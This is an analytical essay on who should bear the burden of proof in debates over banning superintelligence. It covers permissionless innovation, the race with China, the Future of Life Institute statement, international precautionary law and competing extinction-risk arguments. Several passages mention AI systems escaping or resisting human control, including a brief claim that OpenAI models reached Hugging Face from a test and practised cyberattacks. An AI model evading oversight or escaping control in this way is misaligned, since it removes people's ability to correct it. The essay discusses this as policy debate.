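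The best reply is that the institution is the rule under which companies build the models, and a rule can stay the same while everything it governs changes, much as contract law has lasted longer than most of the goods people have bought under it. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* calls "permissionless innovation" the most important regulatory institution for emerging technology. The phrase belongs to Adam Thierer, a policy writer at the R Street Institute, and means that people may try new technologies without asking anybody first. The article relies on the economist Douglass North, who defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on how people deal with each other, including informal ones. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) traced the American rule to decisions Congress made in the 1990s that let digital technology be "born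 free".

I think this reply succeeds, but

 only where the rule is in force. Thierer himself contrasts America's "try-first" policy with a European one that he calls "regulate-first". If the presumption protects whichever rule is established, it protects the European rule in Europe, and a Frenchman who wants to free AI developers from it is the one asking for a change. The United States also has an older rule for medicines and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy independent experts before they sell anything. Both rules are institutions in Whately's sense, and their age does not decide which of them should govern a new kind of machine.

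### The freedom to build new things

Thierer defends permissionless innovation on the ground of freedom, not the age of the practice. In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he said that it "is just about freedom" and compared the alternative to a child having to ask "mother, may I". He told Jared Meyer in an interview that restrictions on human creativity should be a last resort, and that an invention should go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. This position is close to Whately's counter-presumption against restrictions. Unlike the presumption for existing institutions, it covers things that do not exist yet.

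Whately's presumption in favour of books also supports this view, since it must cover even a book published yesterday. He thought it a hardship to make a man prove that there is no ground for accusing his book. Thierer sees a similar hardship for small technology companies, which struggle with paperwork that large ones can afford. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he applies the idea to AI, writing that innovation "should generally be treated as innocent until proven guilty".

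He was arguing against the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a possible harm before anyone has established that it will happen. He objected that the harm done by the principle is hard to see, because it consists of inventions that are never made. He borrowed Thomas Aquinas's remark that a captain whose only aim was to preserve his ship would keep it in port forever. He also argued that rules made in advance miss unforeseen problems, which come to light only when people use a technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, argues that among lawmakers in general, "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not.

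The 2023 letter prompted several arguments of this sort. Thierer (2023) reported in *On Pausing AI* that the AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accepted rules for the risks of particular applications but thought stopping the underlying technology would be a serious mistake. Later that year the investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, named the precautionary principle as an enemy and claimed that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

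Thierer makes an exception, accepting the most extreme precautionary controls when the potential harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. Critics of superintelligence allege such harms, so the two sides disagree less about the principle than about how much proof should trigger the exception. Thierer wrote that critics must do more than hypothesise that an AI innovation carries some risk, and that they need to prove it by weighing costs and benefits. He called precaution "the right default" for autonomous weapons because he thought it "abundantly clear" that their unrestricted use would be catastrophic. Evidence that clear about superintelligence, which nobody has built, may not be available until the harm occurs.

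He would reply that a lower standard lets people stop almost anything by imagining a disaster. That is a fair worry, but permissionless innovation also assumes that society can correct mistakes afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and improved designs. Ball admitted that lawsuits fail in the worst cases. If somebody used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still go mostly uncompensated. When Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead, Ball agreed that liability does not help then and that such risks are a classic case for other kinds of public policy.

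Experts disagree about whether people can learn from their mistakes with advanced AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their views on AI risk. It compares LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep emerging, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure allows no second chance. The comparison doesn't establish who is right, but Thierer's case for trial and error depends on LeCun being right.

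Ball also suspects that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. He may be right, but OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from inside a test, so withholding a release does not prevent all the danger. In a conversation with Rob Wiblin, he adds that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people have an impulse and the state responds to it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, assumes instead that officials will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI and therefore can't wait until it exists.

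The presumption of liberty still holds for most AI, and even ControlAI would leave ordinary AI alone. For superintelligence, the presumption requires critics to first show that the harm could be irreversible and is more than a guess, but it does not entitle developers to wait for certainty. Thierer does not insist on certainty in practice either. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes him as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging industry to regulate itself, but in his 2025 testimony he asked for federal bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models and suggested that Congress give them more authority and money.

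### If one country stops

The third argument is that if one country halted development, others would continue. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump said in his November interview, claiming that China has no guardrails. In September he had argued that winning the race would itself help to deal with the risks, according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Andreessen made a similar case in 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. On this view, somebody else will build superintelligence if one country stops, so stopping departs from the course that events will take anyway and leaves that country worse off.

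Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, concedes that a unilateral ban carries competitive risks that "aren't easily hand-waved away". He also points out that the head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the same statement.

The argument gives a government a strong reason not to stop alone, but a government that offers this reason is trying to meet the burden of proof and has not escaped it. Suppose Omar and a neighbour both fish a shared pond, and the stock is collapsing. Omar says that if he stops, the neighbour will take the rest. He may be right, in which case stopping alone would not save the fish, but he has not shown that emptying the pond needs no defence. The neighbour can say the same about him, and if each treats the other's fishing as settled, neither ever has to justify what they are doing together.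 An American and a Chinese developer can each use the other as an excuse in the same way.

Defenders of the race can reply that a government chooses only for its own country and can't assume an agreement that may never come, so it is sensible to judge a policy against what would happen without it. Ball doubts that countries would cooperate on a ban, and he fears that any body with the sole right to do the research would become a monopoly or a "global governmental cartel", which could be dangerous too. These are serious objections to a joint halt, but they are also claims about what governments can agree on and enforce, and Ball has to support them like any others.

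The evidence about China is mixed. Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal. President Xi has called for a "symphony of international cooperation" on AI, but he was urging countries to share the technology more widely, not to stop building it. Nobody has yet shown whether China would accept a joint halt.

The argument also depends on the race having a lasting winner, and not all opponents of a pause believe it will. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, LeCun is optimistic partly because he expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry and keep any single actor from gaining a decisive advantage. If he is right, a ban in one country would do little to prevent superintelligence, but that country would also lose less than Trump fears, because it could catch up.

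Huang's own remarks suggest that the course of events is less fixed than the argument requires. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August he said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The following month he had a call with Trump, who had spoken against halting a whole industry over fears about risk. Huang told the president that he was right and that "we" would not let it happen, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, which notes that Nvidia profits directly from the growth of AI. Huang would not have needed to make that promise if a slowdown were impossible.

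## The view that a world without superintelligence is the status quo

If a slowdown is possible, as Huang's promise implies, then building superintelligence is a choice, and other people can ask the builders to justify it. Supporters of a prohibition begin with this premise. Nobody has ever lived alongside a superintelligence, and creating one would change everyone's situation. Whately placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an alteration, which on this view is the developer.

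### Why the builders should make the case

Most inventors change the world a little without asking anybody, and Thierer thinks they should be able to. Supporters of a prohibition therefore have to explain why superintelligence is different. One explanation is that a mistake might be irreversible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that nobody knew how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. Given the stakes, he wanted "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He wrote that many of the reassurances he had heard were intuitions with no convincing reasoning behind them.

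Bengio's demand concerns whether the danger is real. Supporters usually appeal to consent to show that developers owe other people a justification. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. Bengio makes a similar complaint in economic terms, saying that the companies take the profits while everyone bears the risk, as happened when drug makers sold thalidomide.

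Requiring everybody's consent can't be a general rule for new technology, because it would stop almost everything. The requirement has more force when somebody exposes others to a grave danger that they can't avoid. A person who distrusts telephones can refuse to own one, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that had escaped control. The argument from consent therefore depends on showing that the danger is serious, which people like Trump deny.

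Supporters also point out that developers know more than their critics. Suppose Omar has the breeder's reports on his new strain of bees, while Ruth has only heard that some breeders worry about it. If Ruth must prove that the bees are dangerous, she will probably fail even if they are, because Omar has the evidence and little reason to share it. If Omar must instead show that they are safe, he has good reason to share the reports.

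Outsiders are in Ruth's position with unreleased models. Late in 2026, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*, Anthropic said it was delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure. Only people with access to the model can judge whether the delay is long enough. Amodei wants the companies to admit evaluators, which would narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders.

But the developers' advantage is their knowledge of present models. The Straits Times reports that Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in August, said after Coxon's resignation that "we don't know how to make sure" AI systems are safe enough to build their own successors. Bengio adds that engineers design how a system learns, not how it will behave, so much of what it learns is opaque to them too. If nobody has the information about superintelligence, access to it can't justify giving developers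 the burden of proof. A better reason is that they would create the danger and could choose not to.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, the company's official position is that people should assume future AI systems are extremely dangerous until proven otherwise. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, though Anthropic itself would judge whether safety had been proven.

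### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would take that judgement away from the companies. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should stay in place at least until most scientists agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute published the statement in October 2025 and reports 71,390 signatures on its website, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

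To meet the first condition, a company would have to persuade scientists in general, most of whom don't work for it, and it could hardly do that without showing them its evidence. They would have to agree that development will be safe, which is a stronger claim than that a safe superintelligence is possible. Opponents would not have to prove anything, since the prohibition would remain as long as enough scientists had doubts. The signatories don't say who would decide when a consensus exists or how broad it must be.

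The second condition, public support, is separate from safety, so a developer who had convinced every scientist would still have to win over the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the first condition but leaves out the second. Even if developers met both conditions, the text would not commit the signatories to lifting the prohibition.

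Ball argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it. If he is right, the prohibition would forbid the work needed to meet its first condition. Bengio's answer is a massive collective effort to discover how to control such systems. Researchers could do much of that work on weaker systems, but nobody knows whether they could learn enough that way. If they couldn't, Russell's safety requirement would be a permanent ban.

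*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95 per cent must include people who have no opinion or who would accept a race under some rules. The 64 per cent is better evidence of support for the prohibition. The poll also covers only one country, though Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, claimed to have asked "humanity".

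Hardin's wording shows that even the institute calls unregulated development the status quo when it describes the present. Like Karpf, the institute does not think that being the status quo gives the practice any protection.

Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* quotes Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and professor at the University of Washington, as "terrified" of what democracies do when they regulate something people don't understand, particularly out of fear. He supports regulation but wants "good solutions, not popular ones". His worry also applies to permitting superintelligence, because a public that doesn't understand the technology is no better placed to judge whether to allow it.

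Supporters can reply that public buy-in is valuable even when the public knows less than the experts. A surgeon usually knows more about an operation than the patient and still needs the patient's agreement. But a majority that refuses superintelligence, unlike a patient who refuses surgery, also decides for sick people who would have taken the risk.

### The burden of proof in international law

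In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which Thierer rejects. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Courts and treaties have since applied the principle to public health and food safety, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI.

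Lawyers read the principle in several ways. The mildest reading only helps a state defend rules it has chosen to make. For instance, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges have allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A stronger reading obliges states to act once there are plausible signs of danger. The strongest moves the burden of proof from opponents of a hazardous activity to those who want to carry it out. Druzin and colleagues think it would be logical to apply the strongest reading to AI developers, and that governments should keep an AI product off the market until people fully understand its possible harms.

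For that last step they cite Judge Christopher Weeramantry. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ended New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests in the Pacific because France had committed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The court let New Zealand come back if anything affected the basis of the judgment. New Zealand returned in August 1995 over underground tests and asked the court at least to declare that France could not lawfully test before assessing the environmental effects.

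Weeramantry dissented when the court refused to reopen the case. In his opinion (International Court of Justice, 1995), he explained that a country in New Zealand's position struggles to prove its case because the country that causes or threatens the damage may hold most of the evidence. New Zealand had put forward what it could, he wrote, but France had the actual information.

In a passage on radioactive waste at sea, Weeramantry wrote that the burden shifts to those who call an action safe once the danger appears prima facie to exist or is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility". New Zealand therefore had to offer more than an accusation first, much as Ruth did with her surveyor's report. Druzin and colleagues describe a lower threshold, a mere presumption of serious and irreversible damage. Weeramantry's threshold would serve them better, because it addresses Thierer's fear that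 people could stop anything by imagining a disaster. They could try to meet it with expert opinion, such as the 2022 survey they cite, in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The argument is weak as an account of current law. The International Court of Justice rejected New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3 because it held that only new atmospheric tests would have affected the 1974 judgment. The majority therefore did not decide who had to prove what. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the court said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that ruling in a footnote and concede in the text that the reversal has not yet won enough international support.

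Weeramantry's reasoning could still guide lawmakers, but France, unlike an AI developer today, had a way to meet the burden. It said that its tests were safe, and Weeramantry noted that an assessment confirming this would have defeated New Zealand's claim. Accepted international standards for such assessments already existed. Nobody has a comparable procedure for superintelligence, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that the people who told him not to worry could not offer a way to demonstrably control even existing general-purpose AI systems. A rule that would have delayed France until it completed a study could therefore stop an AI developer indefinitely.

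Lawmakers could instead ask developers for the assessment itself. The United Nations guidelines that Weeramantry quoted require an assessment to describe practical alternatives, measures to limit the harm and gaps in knowledge. A developer could write such a report now, and an honest one would list large gaps in knowledge. The report would give outsiders the information that Weeramantry thought they lacked, though it would not prove superintelligence safe.

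Druzin and colleagues cite one opponent, the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulators should postpone rules on extinction risk until they know more. In reply, they recall the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told other governments that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said. This reply works only for dangers that give little warning. McGinnis could be right if AI improves slowly enough for regulators to see trouble coming, as LeCun expects.

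### Which world to preserve

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, so it is hard to say what world a prohibition would preserve. A date would be a poor marker, because a 2019 cutoff would take away tools that people now rely on, and a cutoff today would require a reason to count this year's models as part of the status quo but not next year's.

Miotti avoids the problem by defining the status quo as the absence of one capability. He would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including new systems for defence, so the world he wants to preserve can change in every other respect. This is a coherent position. If a town has never had a casino, a proposal to open one departs from the status quo, however much the town has changed in other ways.

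It is harder to say what counts as superintelligence. Miotti describes it as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" that no human can control. If a law used that definition, a company could answer that the ban doesn't cover its system because the system is controllable. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the system is uncontrollable, which would put the burden of proof back on the critics. The Future of Life Institute avoids this by defining superintelligence by ability alone. But its statement sets the threshold at "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's version requires only "most", which a system could reach much sooner.

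Drafters can also set the boundary lower, to keep developers well short of superintelligence. ControlAI's draft does this with its list of precursor skills, but one of them is cyberattack, which OpenAI's models have already practised on Hugging Face. The draft would also forbid automated AI research, some of which may be under way. A wide margin therefore weakens Miotti's answer, because the draft would preserve the present world but ban some of the work people already do.

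The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any such boundary would stay fixed. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that no natural line divides AI from other software. He also estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years. At that rate, answers that cost $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. More and more organisations could then afford a system of any given power, and regulators who wanted to enforce the boundary would have to watch all of them. Hanson fears that they would end up supervising most computers and software, and that this would in effect require a world government.

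Miotti says he does not want a global regulator. He proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else, using the West's control over the chips that training requires. This could work while the most advanced training needs scarce chips. Hanson expects other kinds of hardware to become good enough, and if he is right, the coalition's control would weaken over time. His objection shows that keeping the world free of superintelligence may be difficult, which supporters of a prohibition need to address, but it does not show that superintelligence is already part of the world.

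### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed the objection that, in the world supporters want to preserve, people die of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. If the companies are gambling with people's lives without their consent, anyone who delays them is doing the same to the sick.

Bengio accepts that delay has downsides. But he argues that quickly doubling life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everybody dying, and that it may be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later". He also notes that those arguing for speed are often rich people and companies that stand to profit from it. That is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't refute it.

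Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean the deaths of roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity. Counting only people alive now, a delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if each year of it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, or 7.5 points over ten years. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent could think that possible, but on this calculation someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would reject even a two-year delay, which would need to cut the risk by 1.5 points. The case for waiting is much stronger if superintelligence would prevent only some of the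 deaths, or if future generations count.

It also matters how long "a bit later" is. Hanson sees little reason to think researchers are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI, so he expects a so-called pause could last quite a long time. Supporters of a prohibition largely agree with him about the state of the research, and treat it as the reason to stop. But if the research made no progress, each year of delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk, so supporters need to show that people would use the time well.

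The signatories also reply that narrower AI tools can bring most of the benefits. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the statement, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". If he is right, few people would die because of the wait. Nobody has shown that he is, or that superintelligence would cure diseases that narrower tools could not. Both claims are about machines that don't exist, and by Rescher's rule whoever makes either one has to support it. McGinnis contrasts the certain benefits of AI with its disputed dangers, but the certain benefits come from the kinds of AI that Miotti and the institute would not restrict.

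Druzin and colleagues also rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle. He accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which would allow regulators a large margin of safety against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. But he also wants regulators to choose the least costly means to their end, so supporters of a prohibition would still have to show that less costly measures, such as licensing or Amodei's slower pace, would not be enough.

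Prohibiting a safe superintelligence would be easier to correct than building an unsafe one. A ban would deprive people of the benefits until governments lifted it, whereas an unsafe superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but it assumes that governments would lift the ban once the reason for it had gone. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may reach for emergency powers and that fear can turn law into tyranny, which would also be difficult to reverse. A ban would be safer in this respect if an independent body had to review it and could end it, but the October statement does not provide for such a body.

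## The view that no catastrophe is the default assumption

The case for a prohibition depends on superintelligence being dangerous, and many people, including Trump, start by assuming that it is not. This assumption about the facts puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts extinction.

### The demand for extraordinary proof

Ordinary experience supports the presumption. New technologies arrive all the time, and none has ended the human species. Many predicted catastrophes also never came. Shariatmadari (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict extinction from AI, for the Guardian. He mentions the Y2K bug, which many people expected to cripple computers at the start of 2000, and Thomas Malthus's fears about overpopulation. Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

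A poor record is a reason to check a forecaster's arguments, but Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Yudkowsky and Soares point to dangers that people wrongly played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. False alarms are also hard to interpret. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so Y2K may have been a real danger that they averted. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction in the history books is either false or still open.

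Whately would presume that there will be no catastrophe because extinction by machine contradicts prevailing opinion, and Rescher would do so because it departs from the usual course of things. Both would let forecasters of catastrophe rebut this presumption with ordinary good reasons. Marc Andreessen set a higher standard on the Lex Fridman podcast, where his premises, as Koçak and colleagues list them, included that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also said that arguments for existential risk offer no testable hypotheses and so are closer to religion than to science. He thought they were self-contradictory because they involve a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it. He concluded that the idea of existential risk from AI was unfounded speculation.

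The demand for extraordinary proof applies only if the claim is extraordinary. In the reconstruction, Andreessen never says that it is. The language models added that premise because his argument needs it, and marked it as implicit. Speakers on the podcast left factual premises unstated only about 9 per cent of the time, and his argument depends mostly on this one. All the wording is the models' own. Two doctoral students accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but they compared the chains with summaries that models had also written.

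"Extraordinary" can mean unfamiliar or improbable, and only improbability justifies asking for more proof. If Omar says it rained frogs last night, Ruth should want better evidence than if he says it rained, because she knows how rarely frogs fall from the sky. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an optimist who imagines one scenario, perhaps from the Terminator films, finds it improbable, and dismisses each further scenario the same way. Many improbable scenarios can add up to a probable danger. But the post argues that AI could be harmful, which is much easier to support than the claim that it will kill everyone.

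In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. They were replying to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which said that mitigating this risk should be a global priority. They write that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat, and that current AI does none of these. Because people supply AI's energy and chips, they argue, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humans, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could regard humans as superfluous only if mining, shipping, making chips, and building power plants and data centres no longer required them. They add that people could intervene at each major step towards such an economy.

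The appeal to checkpoints is a good argument against a sudden catastrophe in the near future. It is weaker over a longer period, because people must both notice the danger at a checkpoint and be willing to stop there. Companies have commercial reasons to automate each stage, and by the last stage society might depend too heavily on AI to turn back. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats this appeal as one of three common objections that the press had covered widely but academics had hardly examined.

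### Catastrophe as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the opposite assumption. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* opens with the claim that "The default consequence of artificial superintelligence is human extinction." In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website). Their reason is that nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI's actions agree with human interests.

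They use "default" to mean what they forecast if people go ahead and nothing intervenes, whereas Andreessen and Trump rely on what usually happens. Suppose every lorry that has crossed a bridge weighed 30 tonnes or less and crossed safely. A driver may presume that the next one will too. If the next one weighs 60 tonnes and an engineer calculates that it will break the bridge, she can accept the driver's account of past lorries and still forecast a collapse, because none of them was that heavy.

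The usual course of things therefore supports a presumption only when the new case resembles the old ones. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, Yann LeCun compares AI with the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades without a general theory of safety. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence with a perpetual motion machine, and with writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

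MIRI has to support its forecast, just as the engineer has to show her calculation. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) concedes that predicting in detail what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today. It argues that this is no reason for optimism, since most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people. This argument would be strong if developers picked goals at random, but they train AI to be useful to somebody. Training may not give a system the goals its developers intended, and a system loyal to one company could still harm everyone else, but counting the possible goals does not tell us how likely either outcome is.

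Critics of the book have mostly complained about its evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that a reader would expect the book to be full of evidence for its title, but that it is not. They have an interest in the answer because they run an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. Lawfare, which does not run an AI company, published a review with a similar verdict. The review lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align an AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

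The word "default" can make a forecast sound like a presumption that other people have to rebut. MIRI's research scientists could drop the word without changing their view. MIRI elsewhere states that view as a prediction that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe", and anyone who makes that prediction has to defend it.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to make the optimist defend a position too. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. They describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories.

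| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, suggest that AI will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country or company gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity | It would compete with people for resources and might resist their control |
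| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure accumulate over thousands of years |

Cappelen and colleagues point out that stories of how humanity survives AI may be just as speculative as stories of how AI destroys it. They add that asking for survival stories "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". An optimist who makes only the natural reply to a doom scenario, that it is speculative, has not yet explained which premise of the argument for catastrophe fails.

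Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance that humanity is destroyed as the chance that all four stories fail. This is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance for each story it is about 66 per cent, and with 90 per cent it is 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties in the table rule out the most optimistic figure, and they put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would succeed if it did, for the risk to be as low as 5 per cent.

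These figures cover a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction. An optimist could accept them and still give a much lower figure for literal extinction in the next twenty years.

In a published comment, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees that the stories shift the burden of proof onto people who are confident of survival. Debates about existential risk, she writes, usually assume that humanity will survive and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might prevent this. She welcomes the change because it makes optimists state their assumptions about human institutions as well as machines.

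Estimating the chance of survival first adds no evidence, because that chance is 100 per cent minus the chance of destruction. But it does make the optimist's assumptions visible, and pessimists may have done more of the explaining until now. Koçak and colleagues counted an average of 5.85 premises behind each pessimistic conclusion on the podcast and 5.47 behind each optimistic one, and suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The difference is small and could have other causes.

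The optimist can also fairly reply that someone who gives each of the four survival stories only an even chance is nearly 94 per cent confident of survival, without being able to say which story will come true. The result also depends on the number of stories. A fifth with an even chance would lower the risk to about 3 per cent, below the authors' minimum. The authors mention that someone could add a category for other survival stories, but they doubt that it would vindicate the strong optimist. They are probably right, since it is hard to think of a fifth story that would still have an even chance after the other four had failed.

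### Doubting the danger and asserting safety

Suppose Omar finds a mushroom and Ruth says it is poisonous. If he asks how she knows and she has no good answer, he can reasonably decline to believe her. But he has not learned that the mushroom is safe to eat. To claim that, he would need evidence of his own, such as a reliable identification.

People who dismiss the risk of AI often move between doubting the case for catastrophe and asserting that no catastrophe will happen. The Lawfare reviewer only expresses doubt, calling the book's thesis unproven, and so has nothing further to defend. When Trump says that the disaster "won't happen", he asserts safety. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Speculative" criticises the evidence, but "very unlikely" is a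 judgement about the future that needs its own reason. Her reason was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. That is a survival story based on alignment, and it faces the difficulties that Cappelen and colleagues raise.

Andreessen's argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that the case for danger is bad. A lack of strong evidence counts against a claim when we would expect strong evidence if the claim were true. If Ruth says there is an elephant in the garden and Omar looks and sees none, he should conclude that she is wrong. If she says the oak will fall in a storm next year, the fact that it is standing now is much weaker evidence against her claim. The claim that a machine nobody has built will be dangerous is more like the claim about the oak, although a dangerous trend might appear in weaker systems first.

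### Acting on an improbable prediction

Omar can also think that the mushroom is probably harmless and still refuse to eat it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that causes a loss of 1 would prevent it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100, or 5, without the precaution and 1 with it. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent, since the expected loss without it is then more than 1. At 5 per cent, a person who flatly predicts the catastrophe will most likely be wrong. Trump could therefore be right that the disaster probably won't happen and still be wrong to refuse the precaution.

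The result depends on what the precaution costs and how well it works. If it costs 1 and removes only a fifth of the risk, the expected loss falls from 5 to 4, and the precaution just breaks even. If it costs 6, it is not worth taking even if it works perfectly. Letting outside evaluators into AI companies would plausibly cost little. A prohibition would sacrifice much more if superintelligence would cure diseases, so its supporters need a higher probability of catastrophe or a larger loss to justify it.

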